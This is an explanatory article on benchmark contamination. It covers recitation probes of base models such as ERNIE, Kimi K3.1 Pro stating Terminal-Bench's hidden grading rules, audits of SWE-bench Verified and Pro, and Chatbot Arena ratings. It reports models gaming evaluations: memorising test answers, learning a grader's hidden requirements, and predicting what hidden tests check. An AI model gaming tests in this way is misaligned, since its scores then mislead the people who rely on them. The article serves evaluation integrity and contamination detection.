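Planting copies of a test in training data shows how much a leak can raise a score, but not which released models were trained on leaked tests. Outsiders rarely see the training data, so they have to look for traces of test questions in what a model writes. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported unusually clear traces in base models from Chinese companies.

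### Letting a base model keep writing

A base model continues whatever text it receives, and the probe makes use of this.

1. Give the model a few solved examples in the benchmark's format, followed by one test question.
2. Switch off the signals that normally end its output, so that it keeps writing after its answer until it reaches a length limit.
3. Search the extra text for other items from the same test, ignoring those in the prompt.
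4. Count an item as recovered only if the model wrote the whole question, every answer option and the correct answer. Capitals and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase doesn't count, and neither does a working program that differs from the reference program.

A base model normally starts a new question after answering one, because the prompt looks like a list of questions. A model that has never seen the test should make up its own. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base instead wrote real test questions. In one run on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote matched test items completely, in the order of the test set. That order can't be worked out from the questions themselves, so the model probably learned it from a copy of the test file rather than from individual questions quoted on the web.

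Older methods leave more room for explanations other than training on the test questions. A model may assign a question high probability (a low loss) because its wording is predictable. If a model completes a question after being shown the first half, it may have inferred the rest from that half. The new probe's prompt contains no part of the recovered item.

With WinoGrande, a common-sense test, the prompt can give an item away. The test consists of paired sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one can often write the other. All four models in the study reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of the test, but the researchers rightly don't treat these matches as evidence of a leak.

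### Results for four base models

The researchers tested 20 benchmarks. The other three models came from DeepSeek, Tencent (Hy3) and Xiaomi (MiMo).

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval items recovered | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
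| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 (a subset of MATH) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with recovered items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

These percentages show that ERNIE trained on much of HumanEval, OpenBookQA and GSM8K, and that MiMo trained on much of HumanEval. They are less useful for comparing benchmarks, because the length limit was 256 tokens for MMLU and 4,096 for GPQA, which gave the models much less room to recite MMLU.

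A low percentage doesn't prove that the training data was clean either. The researchers acknowledge that a score of zero means only that their probe found nothing. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval but stricter grading tests. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% counted as recovered under the strict rule. The reference programs can differ between the two datasets, so a model that has memorised one version can fail to match the other. A model may also have learned from an item without being able to recite it, or may recite it only after a different prompt.

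### What the adjusted score measures

The last row of the table gives the paper's Anti-Hack score. To calculate it, the researchers mark every recovered item wrong in a model's ordinary results, then divide the number of answers still correct by the original number of items. On this score, ERNIE falls from first place to last. It also comes last under a looser rule that counts an item as recovered when the model reproduces only the question.

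The adjusted score shows how much of a model's total comes from items it can recite. It doesn't estimate the model's ability, because the model might have solved many of those items anyway. Since ERNIE recited 96.3% of HumanEval, its adjusted score there could not exceed 3.7%, however well it could program. HumanEval, OpenBookQA and GSM8K together account for more than three-quarters of the points ERNIE lost in the adjustment.

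Comparing the items ERNIE reproduced with those it did not is more informative. The paper doesn't report this comparison, but it can be calculated from the published figures.

| Test | ERNIE on recovered items | ERNIE on the rest | Best of the other three models, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| GSM8K | 92% | 86% | 85% |
| GPQA | 76% | 50% | 51% |

On OpenBookQA and GSM8K, ERNIE did nearly as well on the questions it couldn't recite as on those it could. On GPQA it did far worse on the questions it couldn't recite, scoring 50%, about the same as the other models. That suggests the leak raised its GPQA score of 59% by about nine points. The recovered questions might also be easier than the others. Comparing the other three models' scores on the same two groups could test this.

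If we score ERNIE only on items that the probe did not recover, it averages about 84 over the 20 benchmarks and stays first. So the ranking changes because we mark the recovered items wrong, not because ERNIE does poorly on the others. But this average probably overstates ERNIE's ability. If a whole test file was in the training data, the model was also trained on the questions that the probe did not recover. ERNIE answered all six unrecovered HumanEval problems correctly, and it would be odd to treat those six as a clean test.

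ERNIE's true standing is therefore unclear. It may be a strong model with badly contaminated training data. On MATH-500, where the probe recovered nothing from any model, ERNIE scored 74.6% and the next best model scored 69.2%. A fair test would use new questions of the same kinds, such as those in GSM1k for arithmetic.

The adjustment also penalises the cleaner models slightly too much. It counts the WinoGrande matches as wrong answers, even though the researchers say they aren't evidence of a leak. Those matches account for about a third of the points that DeepSeek's and Tencent's models lose.

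### Accident or intent

Test sets can get into training data by accident. According to IT之家's *百度文心开源发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base 高效基座模型，总参数 280B*, a Chinese news report on the release of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, the model's training data included web pages in many languages and code from software repositories, along with bug reports, proposed changes and automatically generated tests. People keep copies of public benchmarks in repositories, so a crawler could easily collect them.

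The uneven pattern is also consistent with the test questions having entered the training data by accident. ERNIE reproduced most of OpenBookQA but only 2.7% of ARC-Challenge, a similar test of school science (unrelated to ARC-AGI), and none of MATH-500 or HellaSwag. A developer trying to inflate its scores would have had little reason to leave out the other three.

An ordinary web crawl doesn't explain why ERNIE recited 85.4% of OpenBookQA while the other three models recited none of it. A model usually needs to see a text many times before it can recite it, as in the experiments with planted copies of MATH. Either the tests appeared many times in Baidu's data or the other companies filtered theirs better. Somebody may have added the tests deliberately, or a filter for high-quality text may have favoured neat questions with correct answers. The model's output doesn't show which of these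 happened, but Baidu's records of where its data came from could.

It is easier to say that Baidu's checks failed, because these were word-for-word copies, which a simple text search would find. *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) advertised the model as "a clean research baseline" for comparing training methods, so Baidu had a particular reason to look. If a researcher trains ERNIE further and its GSM8K score rises, the training may have taught it arithmetic, or only made it better at recalling answers it already had. Baidu doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the findings.

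### Hidden grading rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The probe applies to base models, but most people use post-trained models, which have had further training. Terminal-Bench tests such models as agents by giving them tasks to carry out in a command line, then grades the results with tests hidden from the agent.

In a report of 3 November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, stated some of these hidden requirements as if they were part of its instructions. It did so in 23.3% of attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict a hidden requirement, K3.1 Pro kept following the original requirement.

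*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* includes a partial replication on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. A language model judge looked for hidden rules that were in neither the instructions nor anything the agent had read while working.

| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| When asked to list its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

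One task was to harmonise a tune in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions gave no vocal ranges, but K3.1 Pro listed all four that the hidden test checks. In another task, which involved measuring radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro considered making an extra correction for a physical reason. It then left the correction out on the mistaken grounds that its instructions ruled it out, but the answer it submitted fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

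The nine-to-one split in how often the two models state a hidden rule while solving a task is based on small numbers. If the models were equally likely to state one, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in 50. The difference when the models list their instructions is much too large to be due to chance, but in that setting the researchers start the model's reasoning for it and ask for a list, which the model may fill with plausible guesses. Vocal ranges for four-part harmony, for example, are in many textbooks, so a model could guess them.

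Models in this family are also known to guess about graders. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that K3 brings up evaluation far more often than other models and sometimes mentions a grader when there isn't one. But K3 rarely stated Terminal-Bench's hidden rules, so this habit can't by itself explain why K3.1 Pro did. The edited task is the best evidence against guessing, because a model that had only guessed a rule should drop it when the instructions give the opposite rule.

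The comparison between the two models also suggests that the leak happened during post-training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3. Moonshot gave it a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If those tasks included Terminal-Bench items and the reward came from the hidden tests, the model could have learned the rules by trial and error without reading them. Moonshot could also have trained on similar tasks with similar graders, which would be closer to benchmaxxing. An exact match on an arbitrary number, rather than on a textbook convention, would point to the original tests.

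K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a related test, it scored 38.1% to Astra's 68.1%. We would expect this reversal if training on Terminal-Bench 4.0 had inflated K3.1 Pro's score. However, Claude Fable 5.1 also scored much lower on the science test (40.0%) than on the main one (57.9%), so the two tests may just measure different skills. Moonshot doesn't appear to have responded to the hidden-rule findings.

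### Searching the training data

Developers can search their own training data for test questions directly. *Tmax* (2026), which describes a method for training terminal agents, reports a typical check that flags a training task if its description shares any 13 consecutive tokens with the description of a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task. The check flagged none of the *Tmax* tasks.

Such a search would catch the kind of copying found in ERNIE, but not reworded items like those in Olmo 3's data. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level on the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports in its literature review that datasets derived from a benchmark can also leak it without matching its text. For agents, a check that compares only task descriptions won't detect training that used the same hidden grading rules with a different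 description.

Developers who release a model's weights often keep its training data private, according to the evaluation platform OpenCompass, so outsiders usually can't run this search. They can instead compare the model's loss on the real test with its loss on a newly written imitation. If the model predicts the real questions much better, they were probably in its training data. As with GSM1k, this works only if the imitation closely matches the original.

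### Questioning the model

Other methods require only sending questions to a model. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tried several of these methods on MMLU with six models from 2024 and 2025. Their results illustrate how easily such methods can mislead.

The researchers first searched the web for 513 questions and found substantial matching text, including the correct answer, for 13.8% of them. A crawler could have collected these questions, but the search doesn't show that any model trained on them. The researchers also estimated that the leaks added about four percentage points to accuracy, but they assumed the size of this effect rather than measuring it. They multiplied accuracy by the share of leaked questions and then by a fixed factor of 0.4.

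Next they had GPT-4o reword 100 questions in two ways, as simple paraphrases and as versions that referred to things indirectly, for example by describing a person instead of naming them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5% on the indirect versions. Memorisation could explain the drop, but so could the rewording, if it made the questions harder or less clear. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall on either version, and it rose nine points on the paraphrases. This could be because its own wording is easier for it to interpret, but with 100 questions the gain could also be chance.

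The third method hides part of a question and asks the model to fill it in. This is a good test of memorization when the hidden part is a wrong answer option, because knowing the subject doesn't tell you which wrong answers the question writer chose. The models reproduced the hidden option exactly in 14.2% of cases. Some of these matches will be lucky guesses, because wrong options often follow a pattern, such as a series of round numbers.

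The paper's headline figure is much higher, with 72.5% of questions showing signs of memorisation, but this includes cases where the model got only half the words of the option right or filled in a single missing word in the question. Filling in a missing word is an ordinary language skill, and anyone who knows some biology can complete "photosynthesis takes place in the ___ of plant cells" without having seen the test. The paper compares the models with a random pick from the whole vocabulary, which is far too low a standard.

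DeepSeek-R1's results look like a technical fault. It answered only 29.2% of the original multiple-choice questions correctly, barely better than guessing, while DeepSeek's less specialised V3 model answered 67.7% correctly. R1 never reproduced a hidden option or word exactly, but it had the highest rate of partial matches, at 76.6%. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as an unusual kind of memorisation. More likely, their program read R1's long reasoning instead of its final answer, since such a passage will contain many of the words in a question's options but almost never match one exactly.

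### Detection after reinforcement learning

Most of these methods work less well when the test questions were used in reinforcement learning. In ordinary training, a model learns to predict every token of a document, including the test question, so it may later recite the question or assign it a high probability. In reinforcement learning, the question is usually only the input, and training adjusts what the model writes in response. A model could be trained on a test question hundreds of times and learn to answer it very well without getting any better at reproducing its text.

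The response is a better place to look, but it is harder to interpret. Some detection methods rely on the fact that a model tends to give a memorised answer with little variation, but reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's answers less varied, even on questions it has never seen. Changing the question can still reveal a problem, as it did with K3.1 Pro and with the altered coding tasks of the MaxxBench test. A fall in the score shows that the model's skill is narrow, but not whether it was trained on the test or on imitations of it.

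For agents, testers can also read the transcript. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model reads the transcript and rates how much access the agent had to the answer, from 0 to 3. The rating must be at least 1 if the agent seems to have had the exact question and solution in its training data. This can catch a model that mentions a rule nobody gave it, but it will miss one that applies the rule without mentioning it, which may become more common as models write down less of their reasoning.

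The recitation probe gives the strongest evidence, but it needs a base model that testers can run freely. The leading American companies don't offer one for their best models, so the probe can find leaks only in models whose base weights are published. DeepSeek and Tencent did fairly well in the comparison, but nobody can say whether the closed models would have done better or worse. Angulo and colleagues argue that a closed model's contamination should often be listed as "unknown", because prompting the model from outside can reveal a leak but can't rule one out.

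## SWE-bench Verified and the coding tests written to replace it

The answers to SWE-bench, a 2023 test of repairing real software, are much harder to keep out of training data than the answers to a quiz, because SWE-bench's answers are now part of the software. Training a model on the current code of Django, a popular framework for building websites, exposes it to the solutions to many of SWE-bench's Django tasks, even if the test itself is not in the training data.

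### From a bug report to a graded task

SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, according to *UTBoost* (2025). Each task pairs an issue, a public report of a bug or missing feature, with the code change that the project's developers accepted to resolve it.

1. Restore the project's code to its state just before the change.
2. Give the model that code and the text of the issue, but hide the official fix and its tests.
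3. Let the model edit the code.
4. Run two kinds of test on the result. One kind fails on the old code and passes with the official fix, which shows whether the model has resolved the issue. The other passes both before and after the fix, which shows whether the model has broken anything else.
5. Count the task as solved only if every test passes.

In one Django task, the username check wrongly accepts names ending in a line break. The official fix replaces a dollar sign with `\Z` in two regular expressions. A model can fix the bug differently and still pass if the tests check only the program's behavior.

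Many of the original tests checked more than that, and some issues were too vague to have one right answer. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, to filter out those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. The 500 they kept became SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the number of developers at 93 and cites Epoch's earlier estimate that 5–10% of the remaining tasks had errors.

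### OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and audited the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

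They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required particular details of the code that a correct solution need not share. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that the description didn't specify. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, which is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Some coverage applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. Theory Delta, an online guide, lists "59.4% of test cases found flawed". The true share of the 500 is probably somewhat higher than 16%, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Few of those are likely to have overly strict tests, because o3 passed them consistently, but their tests could be too weak, which an audit of failures would not reveal.

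One of the 82 comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure, and the issue was that these diagrams ignored type hints, the notes programmers add to say what kind of value a variable holds. Pylint's developers fixed this partly by writing a new helper function named `get_annotation`. The official tests import that function by name, although the name doesn't appear in the issue. If a model fixes the diagrams without creating a function of that name, Python reports an import error before any test in the file can run, and the model fails the task.

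A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, shows the other kind of fault. The task description covers only one issue, a function that misses one solution of a certain type of equation. The official fix also resolved two other issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the issue in the description but failed the tests for the two it didn't mention.

### Asking models to recall the fixes

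OpenAI also tested whether models had memorized the answers. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each Verified task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, official fix and tests, and allowed it 15 turns to try different prompts. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not supplied too much of the answer itself.

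In the clearest example, Gemini 3 Flash was given only the ID of the Django username task and wrote out the official fix exactly, including the line numbers. Django's current code contains the new search pattern but does not link it to the ID, so Gemini had probably seen a record of the change, either on the code-sharing site GitHub or in a copy of the benchmark.

Another example is weaker than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.2 output an official fix exactly, after a hint that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 did write the right two lines, which stop the login if the username or password is missing, but it put them in the wrong place. They run before Django checks whether the person is logging in with something else, such as an email address, so they could lock some people out. The hint doesn't mention passwords, so that detail may come from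 memory, but a good programmer could have worked out the rest.

OpenAI reports that all three models recalled fixes or exact details for some tasks, but does not say how many tasks. The probe shows that answers had leaked, but not how much the leaks raised the models' scores.

OpenAI had created Verified, so the audit exposed faults in its own work. But it also had an interest in discrediting the benchmark, because its competitor Anthropic held the record of 80.9% with Claude Opus 4.5.

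### Why narrow tests reward having seen the answer

A leaked answer helps most when the tests require something nobody could work out from the task description. Another Django task requires an `edit_only` setting that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's private reasoning on this task included the fact that Django had added `edit_only` in about version 4.1, and a prediction that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible.

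If the 82 faulty tasks in Verified were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, a model that could repair every bug but had never seen the official fixes would score 83.6%. An equally capable model that remembered all the required names and extra behaviour would score 100%. The best real model had reached 80.9%, so most of the room left for improvement was in the tasks where memory mattered most.

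Some of this memory is useful. A human expert on Django would also know about `edit_only` from the release notes. But it won't help a model repair a company's private code, which is the work many customers want to predict from the score.

### Three designs against remembered answers

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in 2025. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes two defences against contamination. The public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share that software on the same terms. Scale expected this to deter AI companies from training on the code. The private tasks use start-up code that has never been public.

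The tasks in SWE-bench Pro come from the history of existing projects, like those in SWE-bench, but people rewrote each description and added a list of requirements. When Pro launched, the best models scored about 23% on it, compared with more than 70% on Verified.

A copyleft licence discourages training on code but doesn't prevent it. OpenAI found some leaks in SWE-bench Pro too, though they were rarer than in Verified and no model reproduced a whole fix. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) notes that the launch pages for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both include notes about possible memorisation with their Pro scores.

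DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks across 91 projects, all written from scratch and not taken from existing fixes. Nobody has submitted the solutions to the projects, so they aren't in the projects' public code. Many of the people who wrote the tasks maintain the projects involved. Epoch AI notes that the hand-written tests check what the program does, not how the model wrote it. In the talk *DeepSWE*, Datacurve engineer Shi (2026) says that the task descriptions are about half as long as Pro's, while the reference solutions have about five times as many lines.

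This protection weakens over time. Datacurve publishes the tasks and reference solutions, so developers can train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released in October 2026, tests for this by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, so that a model that repeats a memorized solution should fail.

| Test | Source of the tasks | Tasks | Defence against remembered answers |
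|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Past fixes in 12 Python projects | 500 | None built in |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | Past changes in 11 projects | 731 | Copyleft licences |
| DeepSWE | New tasks for 91 projects | 113 | Solutions never added to the projects |
| MaxxBench | Altered DeepSWE tasks | 89 | Old solutions no longer fit |

### What the drops on MaxxBench mean

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the MaxxBench comparison with two models in one harness.

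| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Altered tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

Each model had four attempts at every original task and two at every altered one. If the attempts were independent, each drop has a standard error of about four points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain either drop, but it could easily explain the difference between them.

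Harder tasks could explain part or all of the drops, because an extra requirement gives a model one more thing to get wrong. If every altered task added one requirement, and a model that could solve the original met the new requirement 82% of the time, DeepSeek's score would fall from 75.8% to 62% and Kimi's from 83.8% to 69%. Those scores are close to the real results, and they assume neither model had seen DeepSWE before. The paper concludes only that the models may have overfitted, and the drops don't support a stronger conclusion.

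There is separate evidence that K3.1 Pro had learned the hidden rules of Terminal-Bench, so some overfitting to DeepSWE would not be surprising. But DeepSeek's drop was nearly as large as K3.1 Pro's.

Researchers could also run the same comparison on models released before DeepSWE. The drop in their scores would show how much harder the altered tasks are. Reading the failed attempts would help too. A model that implements the old requirement after reading the new one is probably relying on memory, while one that attempts the new requirement and makes a mistake may have failed because the task was harder.

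### Two audits of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended Pro for less than five months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published, reports that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate these under a researcher's supervision, and also had panels of five engineers review them. The agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered tasks the filter had not flagged.

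A model can pass some of the broken tasks. If 200 of the 731 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, but the best model's score of 80.3% requires about 587 passes. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or 105 by the engineers' count. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. On others, the model may have guessed the hidden requirement, remembered it or looked up the fix.

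OpenAI sells the models that these tests rank. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI published the audit in the week it released GPT-5.6 Sol. Scale AI had the opposite interest, since a discredited benchmark would reflect badly on it, but its own review reached a similar conclusion.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. The team came from Scale AI and Reflection AI and included one of Pro's original builders.

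| Main fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the task or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the grading software or test machine | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| All | 391 | 89 |

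The total is 66% of the tasks, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but over half of these had faults in the grading set-up. Many of the repairs to the set-up only stopped the grader from running irrelevant tests, and may never have changed a score. The first four rows, which cover faults in the instructions and tests, add up to 212 tasks, or 29%. This is very close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two groups may not have picked the same tasks.

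The team required the instructions to state any behaviour that the tests check, but not how the official solution achieves it. For each task that the engineers corrected in the main review, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the official solution had to solve it from the new text. If that engineer's solution failed the hidden tests, the repair was not good enough. This is a much stronger check than asking people whether a description looks clear. Some faults appear only when a sensible solution fails the tests, which may be why three reviewers per task did not catch them all in Verified.

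In one Pro task, the model had to write code that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the tests required the program to use the folder name without its ending, so "Sample.app" should become "Sample". The instructions didn't include this rule, and none of the models in the team's earlier runs passed. After the team added the rule, all five systems it tried passed.

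On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and the weakest of 11 systems, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 87.2%. Pro had therefore looked difficult partly because of its faults. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public fixes are older than the models, so the scores may also be high because the models remembered the fixes. Altering the V2 tasks as MaxxBench does would be one way to test this.

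To separate the leading models, the team also selected 51 hard tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Scores on these range from 52.9% to 98.0%. This is also adversarial filtering, but it is milder than the filtering used for Humanity's Last Exam because only two families had to fail each task and experts then checked the tasks.

### Solutions that pass but don't work

OpenAI's audit of Verified started from tasks that a model kept failing, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from solutions that had passed, to find tests that are too weak. The researchers, from Columbia, Berkeley and George Mason universities, were promoting a new auditing tool, which looks more useful the more faults it finds, but they were not defending a benchmark of their own.

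1. An AI agent splits the task description into separate requirements.
2. It looks for requirements that a passing solution may have missed, and writes new tests for them.
3. It discards any new test that the official solution fails.
4. If the model's solution fails one of the remaining tests, a second agent checks whether the description really required that behaviour.

A solution that fails a test approved in the last step counts as refuted.

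| Test | Passing solutions | Share refuted | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |

One DeepSWE task asked for a way to assign values to a list in steps, including backwards. A model's solution copied the values one at a time. This works when the values come from another list, which was the only case the official tests covered. But if a program reverses the list 1, 2, 3 by assigning it to itself backwards, the solution overwrites the 3 before copying it and produces 1, 2, 1.

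DeepSWE's high figure is awkward for Datacurve, which wrote the tests by hand to avoid the faults of tests taken from old fixes. According to Shi, Datacurve's own review found that DeepSWE's graders wrongly passed or failed fewer solutions than Pro's did. Datacurve, like Scale, sells training data for coding models, so it has an interest in showing that its work is better.

The two findings may be compatible, because DeepSWE's tasks are much larger. If a model has a 3% chance of missing each untested requirement, it will miss at least one of five 14% of the time, and at least one of 20 about 46% of the time. A higher share of refuted solutions therefore doesn't prove that the tests were written more carelessly. The DeepSWE figures also come from several models, while those for Verified and Pro come from GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

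The number of passing solutions that count as wrong depends on how strictly one reads the task. Yao and colleagues also tried a shortcut, reusing each new test on every solution to the same task. On DeepSWE this rejected 64% of the passing solutions, but the full method confirmed only about half of those rejections. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions, which leave it unclear whether a behaviour was required. The agents in the full method also had to make this judgement, so its figure of 43.5% is better read as a rough estimate than as a count of wrong solutions.

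Human reviewers were more lenient. Dan and colleagues gave weak tests as the main fault in only 34 of Pro's 731 tasks (about 5%), and OpenAI's engineers did so in 9.4%. If the stricter standard is right, the near-perfect scores on V2 are too high, because V2 kept almost all of the original tests and incomplete solutions can still pass them.

### Why Pro scores were so much lower than Verified scores

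Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on Verified and 45.9% on Pro, which Scale designed to be harder to leak. The tests also differ in several other ways, so the 35-point gap is not a reliable measure of how much leaked answers raised the Verified score.

Pro's tasks often require changes to several files, and many are in languages other than Python. They were also faulty more often than Verified's. If every faulty task were impossible, a perfect model would score about 84% on Verified and 70% on Pro, so the faults would account for 14 points of the 35-point gap. They probably account for less, since models passed some of the faulty tasks.

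Pro's prompt may also have lowered scores. It told models that the tests were already taken care of, and Shi reports that this discouraged even strong models from testing their own work. In runs of three other models on V2, Dan and colleagues found that testing after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of solving a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests the instruction could have hurt performance.

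Different harnesses are less likely to explain most of the gap. Yao and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests with the same harness and settings, and its scores still differed by 29 points.

SWE-bench Pro is also an imperfect baseline. If leaked answers raised scores on both tests, the gap between the scores would understate the leaks' effect on Verified. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to compare old and new tasks of matched difficulty from the same projects, with equally good graders.

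### Publishing the audit with the score

Ganhotra proposes a rule for all of these tests, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, anyone who publishes a ranking should report how people checked the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what they did about leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the test is cleaner than the rest, they should give the two parts separate scores.

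OpenAI's audits don't meet this standard. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published its overall findings on Verified and Pro but not its verdict on each task. With a list of the 82 faulty tasks in Verified, anyone could have recalculated old scores using only the other 418.

The rule has a drawback, because a public list of unstated requirements would show developers exactly what to train for. Where possible, it is better to put the missing requirements into the instructions, as Dan and colleagues do, so that every model receives them and having memorized them gives no advantage.

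Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal tests. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test without saying what the test contained or how anyone had checked it. Secrecy protects the test from leaks but prevents outsiders from finding its faults. Independent auditors could inspect the tasks in confidence and publish only the share that are faulty.

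### The tests in late 2026

Epoch AI now labels Verified "Flawed". OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of Pro and called for new tests written by experienced developers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories. Artificial Analysis uses DeepSWE instead. V2 is too easy to rank the best models, but it can still distinguish between cheaper ones and compare systems' spending per solved task.

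DeepSWE may not distinguish the leading models for much longer. In July 2026 Shi could still point to clear differences between them, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 83.8% on 89 of the benchmark's tasks leaves limited room for improvement. Some of the remaining failures may again be caused by faulty tests.

*SWE-Bench ProMax*, another replacement, has 170 tasks in reorganising code across many files without changing what the code does. Its builders rewrote every description and reviewed the tests by hand to remove the faults that OpenAI had found in Verified. The best model they tested solved 41.2% of the tasks. Pro had looked even harder when it came out, so no one can say how much of ProMax's difficulty is real until someone audits the tasks that models fail.

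## Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 submission

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. It has no fixed tasks or answer key, unlike SWE-bench, whose answers could leak because its tasks stay the same. Researchers at Berkeley and two other Californian universities launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena.

### From votes to ratings

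Visitors to Chatbot Arena type whatever they like and get answers from two unnamed models that the site picks. They can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie or "both are bad", and they learn the models' names only after voting (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

A plain count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for turning paired comparisons into ratings. If models A and B have ratings *R_A* and *R_B*, then

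P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R_B* − *R_A*) / 400))

The software calculates the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that a 400-point lead on this scale means odds of about 10 to 1. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and a 15-point lead means winning only 52%.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Chatbot Arena* that fixed tests leak into training data over time and don't capture the open-ended way people use chatbots. Users of their site wrote the questions themselves, so developers couldn't memorise them in advance. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, in more than 100 languages.

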